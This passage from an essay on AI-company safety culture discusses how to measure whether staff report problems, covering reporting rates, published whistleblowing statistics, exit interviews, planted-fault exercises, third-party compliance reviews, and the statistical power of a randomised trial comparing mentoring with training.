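Suppose staff at the invented company notice 100 problems in the first year and report 21. The next year the company fixes some of the causes and earns more trust, so staff notice 80 problems and report 33.6% of them, or about 27. Reports rise by more than a quarter although there are fewer problems, much as the better-led hospital units had more recorded errors.

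Stubben and Welch's finding that more reports went with less legal trouble fits this reading, but the link was modest. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, an increase of one standard deviation in use of the reporting system went with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 9.1% less paid in settlements.

A company's total number of reports also doesn't show what the reports are about. Stubben and Welch found that 54.9% of reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and only 8.1% concerned workplace safety. An AI company should count safety concerns separately, because a dispute over promotions could double its total without revealing anything about its safety norm.

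To tell whether a rise in reports is good news, auditors can compare the reports with a random sample of test logs. Suppose they find 40 problems in the sample that staff should have reported, and staff had already reported 10 of them. The reporting rate is then about 25%, although with so few cases it could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%. The auditors should then ask why the other 30 went unreported. If people missed them, the team needs better testing, but if people saw them and said nothing, it needs more trust.

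An assessor can also check whether each public dispute appears in the company's internal records. AIWI looked at six AI whistleblowers whose identities are known and found that all had tried internal channels first. If a concern that reached the newspapers is missing from the records, smaller ones are probably missing too.

#### Publishing the figures

AIWI wants AI companies to publish outcome statistics as well as policies. Its suggestions include the number of reports received and resolved, complaints of retaliation, the share of reports made anonymously, how satisfied the people who reported were, and how many of them later left the company. It found that none of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral) published such figures. AIWI compiled its table before Anthropic published its policy, but no company seems to have released outcome figures since. One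 AI company, which AIWI has not named, sent it a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

The share of reporters who leave within a year may be the most revealing of these figures, but the assessor should compare it with the share of colleagues in similar jobs who left over the same period. If there are only 20 reporters, a single resignation for family reasons would raise the share by five percentage points.

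Publishing outcomes is common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. In England's National Health Service, staff can take concerns to "Freedom to Speak Up" guardians, who handled 18,113 cases between April and September 2025, almost the same as a year earlier (18,163). Patient Safety Learning, which reports these figures, interprets the steady number as a sign that staff are still willing to speak up. That may be right, but the number could also have stayed level if problems had increased and willingness had fallen. AI companies would therefore need to publish survey results alongside the counts.

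### How quickly a company closes a case

A short time to resolution is not necessarily a good sign, because a company can achieve it by dismissing every report. Over 90% of the companies Soltes contacted replied in good time, so the common suspicion that companies ignore their hotlines seems exaggerated. But some of the prompt answers were bad. When asked about bribery, companies with signs of weak internal controls were more likely to say, without asking for any details, that it was fine to go ahead.

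Replying is also much easier than investigating. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home security company. The company's hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year, and before 2014 nobody had investigated them adequately. In one case, more than seven calls over two years had pointed to the same theft, which cost the company over $100,000. Acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

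Anonymous reports may get less attention than named ones. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes an experiment in which 83 experienced audit committee members judged an allegation of financial misconduct by executives and decided how many resources to devote to it. The researchers found that committee members can fail to investigate anonymous allegations sufficiently. An assessor should therefore compare how the company handled anonymous and named reports of similar seriousness.

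Average resolution times often leave out cases that are still open. If a company closes eight concerns in five days each and leaves two open for 200 days, it can truthfully report an average of five days. A more useful measure for safety concerns would be how many people got a reasoned answer before the decision they were worried about. The newcomer needed an answer within ten days, so even an excellent investigation in the third week would have come too late to affect the release.

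### Exit interviews

In exit interviews, people may describe problems they kept quiet about before, because they have less to fear from their manager. But they may still want a good reference or hold shares in the company, and someone who has fallen out with a supervisor may exaggerate. Exit interviews also miss everyone who has come to tolerate the problem and stayed.

Contracts can affect the answers too. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses still allow staff to raise concerns internally, but a researcher leaving after the dispute over the company's exit agreements might not realise this. The interviewer should explain it at the start.

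Someone outside the personnel department could call former employees six months after they leave, when they have settled into another job. The interviewer could ask about the last time they saw a problem and what they did, which is harder to answer with a general complaint than "Why are you leaving?" Asking a random sample of current staff the same questions would show whether the people who left had an unusual experience.

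### Planting a problem

A practice exercise comes closest to showing what people do. An assessor could copy an ordinary test log, remove the entries for several runs, and give the altered copy to a team as part of its normal work. The assessor would then record who noticed the gaps, who told someone, how long it took and how that person responded.

Suppose 50 people receive the altered log and 12 (24%) report it. Interviews afterwards show that only 30 had noticed the gaps, so 40% of those who noticed spoke up. Teaching people to have the courage to speak up would not help the 20 who missed the gaps.

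The exercise can mislead because reporting a gap in a log is much easier than objecting to a launch that an executive favours. People also hear about the exercise quickly, so a second one may measure how well they recognise exercises. The assessor could vary the problem and sometimes plant one that reflects badly on a senior person, provided that person has agreed.

Deceiving staff with planted faults can destroy the trust the company wants to measure. Managers should announce that these exercises will take place during the year, keep individual results out of performance reviews, and explain each exercise as soon as it ends. Somebody must also be ready to step in before a planted fault delays a real release or leads someone to alert a regulator.

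### Outside review

Most of these measures are easier to believe when an outsider collects them. In a third-party compliance review, an independent organisation checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) argue for such reviews in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* and note that Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning them. The reviews they describe do not assess whether the framework itself is good enough, so a company could pass with a weak one.

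Homewood and colleagues propose three levels of review, which differ in the evidence reviewers examine. The most basic relies on documents such as published policies and organisation charts. The second adds internal reports and staff interviews, and the most thorough also includes technical sources such as code and monitoring systems. Only the last two could reveal much about a norm, because an organisation chart looks the same whether or not staff dare to use the reporting lines it shows. In the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, researchers similarly urge regulators to check whether staff follow ethical safeguards in practice, as well as whether the documents exist.

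No type of reviewer is ideal. Large accounting firms have long experience of compliance work but know little about advanced AI, while organisations that evaluate AI models have the opposite problem. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two. Any reviewer that hopes for repeat business also has a reason to be lenient. If a framework is vague enough, almost any behaviour complies with it.

#### When staff hold back

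Staff may also tell reviewers less than they know. According to Homewood and colleagues, staff may fear retaliation, expect nothing to change, want to protect their pay, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Some may also fear creating evidence that the company knew about a danger, which could count against it in court. The disputed dismissals at OpenAI may have made researchers more cautious.

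Homewood and colleagues propose anonymous surveys, private interviews, stronger whistleblower protection and clear instructions about what staff should share. The instructions may be the quickest improvement. Before the review, a company could give all staff a letter naming the reviewer and permitting them to answer any question about safety, with a short list of exceptions. The reviewer could also interview more people than it needs, chosen at random, so that being called in would not suggest that someone had complained.

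Another of their proposals, bonuses for compliance, could easily backfire. They cite research in which groups behaved dishonestly when their members shared a reward. If a whole team loses its bonus when a reviewer finds a violation, everyone has a reason to want the newcomer to keep quiet. It would be safer to reward a team for reporting its own problems before the reviewer finds them.

Homewood and colleagues also cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management, which gives some reason for optimism. Even when staff and executives give the same answers, a reviewer should check them against the logs.

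### A fair comparison of mentoring and training

These measures can show whether people report problems but not why. A company would need to assign people to mentoring or training at random to find out which works better.

A company with 240 researchers in 30 teams of eight could compare a practical course with mentoring. Fifteen teams would take the course, and each person in the other fifteen would get a mentor from outside their team. The company would assign whole teams because colleagues talk to each other, and a course for half a team would soon influence the rest. Both groups would spend the same number of hours, so that neither method benefits from extra time. Everyone would receive the same written policy.

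Six months later, all the teams do an exercise with a planted problem. Assessors score each person on whether they noticed the problem, checked it and told somebody who could act, without knowing which group the person's team was in. The company should publish its scoring rules before the trial starts and count every team in the group it was assigned to, even if some mentors never turned up. Otherwise it could drop the failures and make mentoring look better than it is.

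#### How much 240 people can reveal

People in the same team tend to behave alike, so eight teammates provide less information than eight people from different teams. If we assume a correlation of 0.2 between teammates, the effective sample size is the number of people divided by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.4. The 240 researchers therefore provide as much information as 100 independent people, or 50 in each group.

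To have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level, a difference must be at least (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/50) = 0.56 standard deviations. This is larger than the average effect of ethics courses on judgement, and the difference between two useful methods is probably smaller than the effect of either. If the company only counted who reported the problem, and 21% did so in one group, about 47% would have to do so in the other. A trial of this size could easily find no clear difference between mentoring and training even if one was considerably better.

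The result depends on the assumed correlation. If the correlation were only 0.05, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.42. Uneven team sizes and people leaving would make the trial less sensitive, as would the small number of teams, which the simple formula doesn't account for.

Adding teams helps much more than making them bigger:

| Trial, with a correlation of 0.2 | Equivalent number of independent people | Smallest difference it could reliably detect |
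|---|---|---|
| 30 teams of 8 (240 people) | 100 | 0.56 |
| 30 teams of 16 (480 people) | 120 | 0.51 |
| 60 teams of 8 (480 people) | 200 | 0.40 |
| 150 teams of 8 across five companies (1,200 people) | 500 | 0.25 |

#### Staggering the start

Another weakness of comparing only two methods is that, if both groups score the same, the methods may work equally well or not at all. A third group that receives neither method would distinguish these possibilities, but splitting 240 people three ways would raise the smallest detectable difference between any two groups to about 0.69.

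The company could instead stagger the start by putting the teams in random order, beginning with six and adding six more every two months. The teams still waiting would serve as the comparison. Managers may find this easier to accept, because every team would eventually get the programme. The assessor would have to compare teams on the same date, because a widely reported dismissal or accident could change behaviour across the company during the rollout.

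Staggering the start dates works best for testing one method against nothing. To compare mentoring with training, half the teams could start with mentoring and half with training, then swap after six months. Only the first six months would give a clean comparison, because people would carry what they learned from the first method into the second.

#### Pooling across companies

Five companies of this size could together detect a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations, which is closer to what ethics courses have achieved on tests of judgement. Each company would have to assign its own teams at random, so that a company with an unusually open culture didn't end up with all the mentored teams. All five would need to use the same exercise and scoring. Pooling the results would give some idea of whether mentoring works better in some companies than others, although five companies are too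 few to explain why.

Rival companies may not want to show each other how many of their researchers ignored a planted fault. A university could hold the data and publish only the combined result. If that proved too difficult, the companies could run their own trials with the same exercise and release each group's average score and how much scores varied within and between teams, so that someone could combine the results later.
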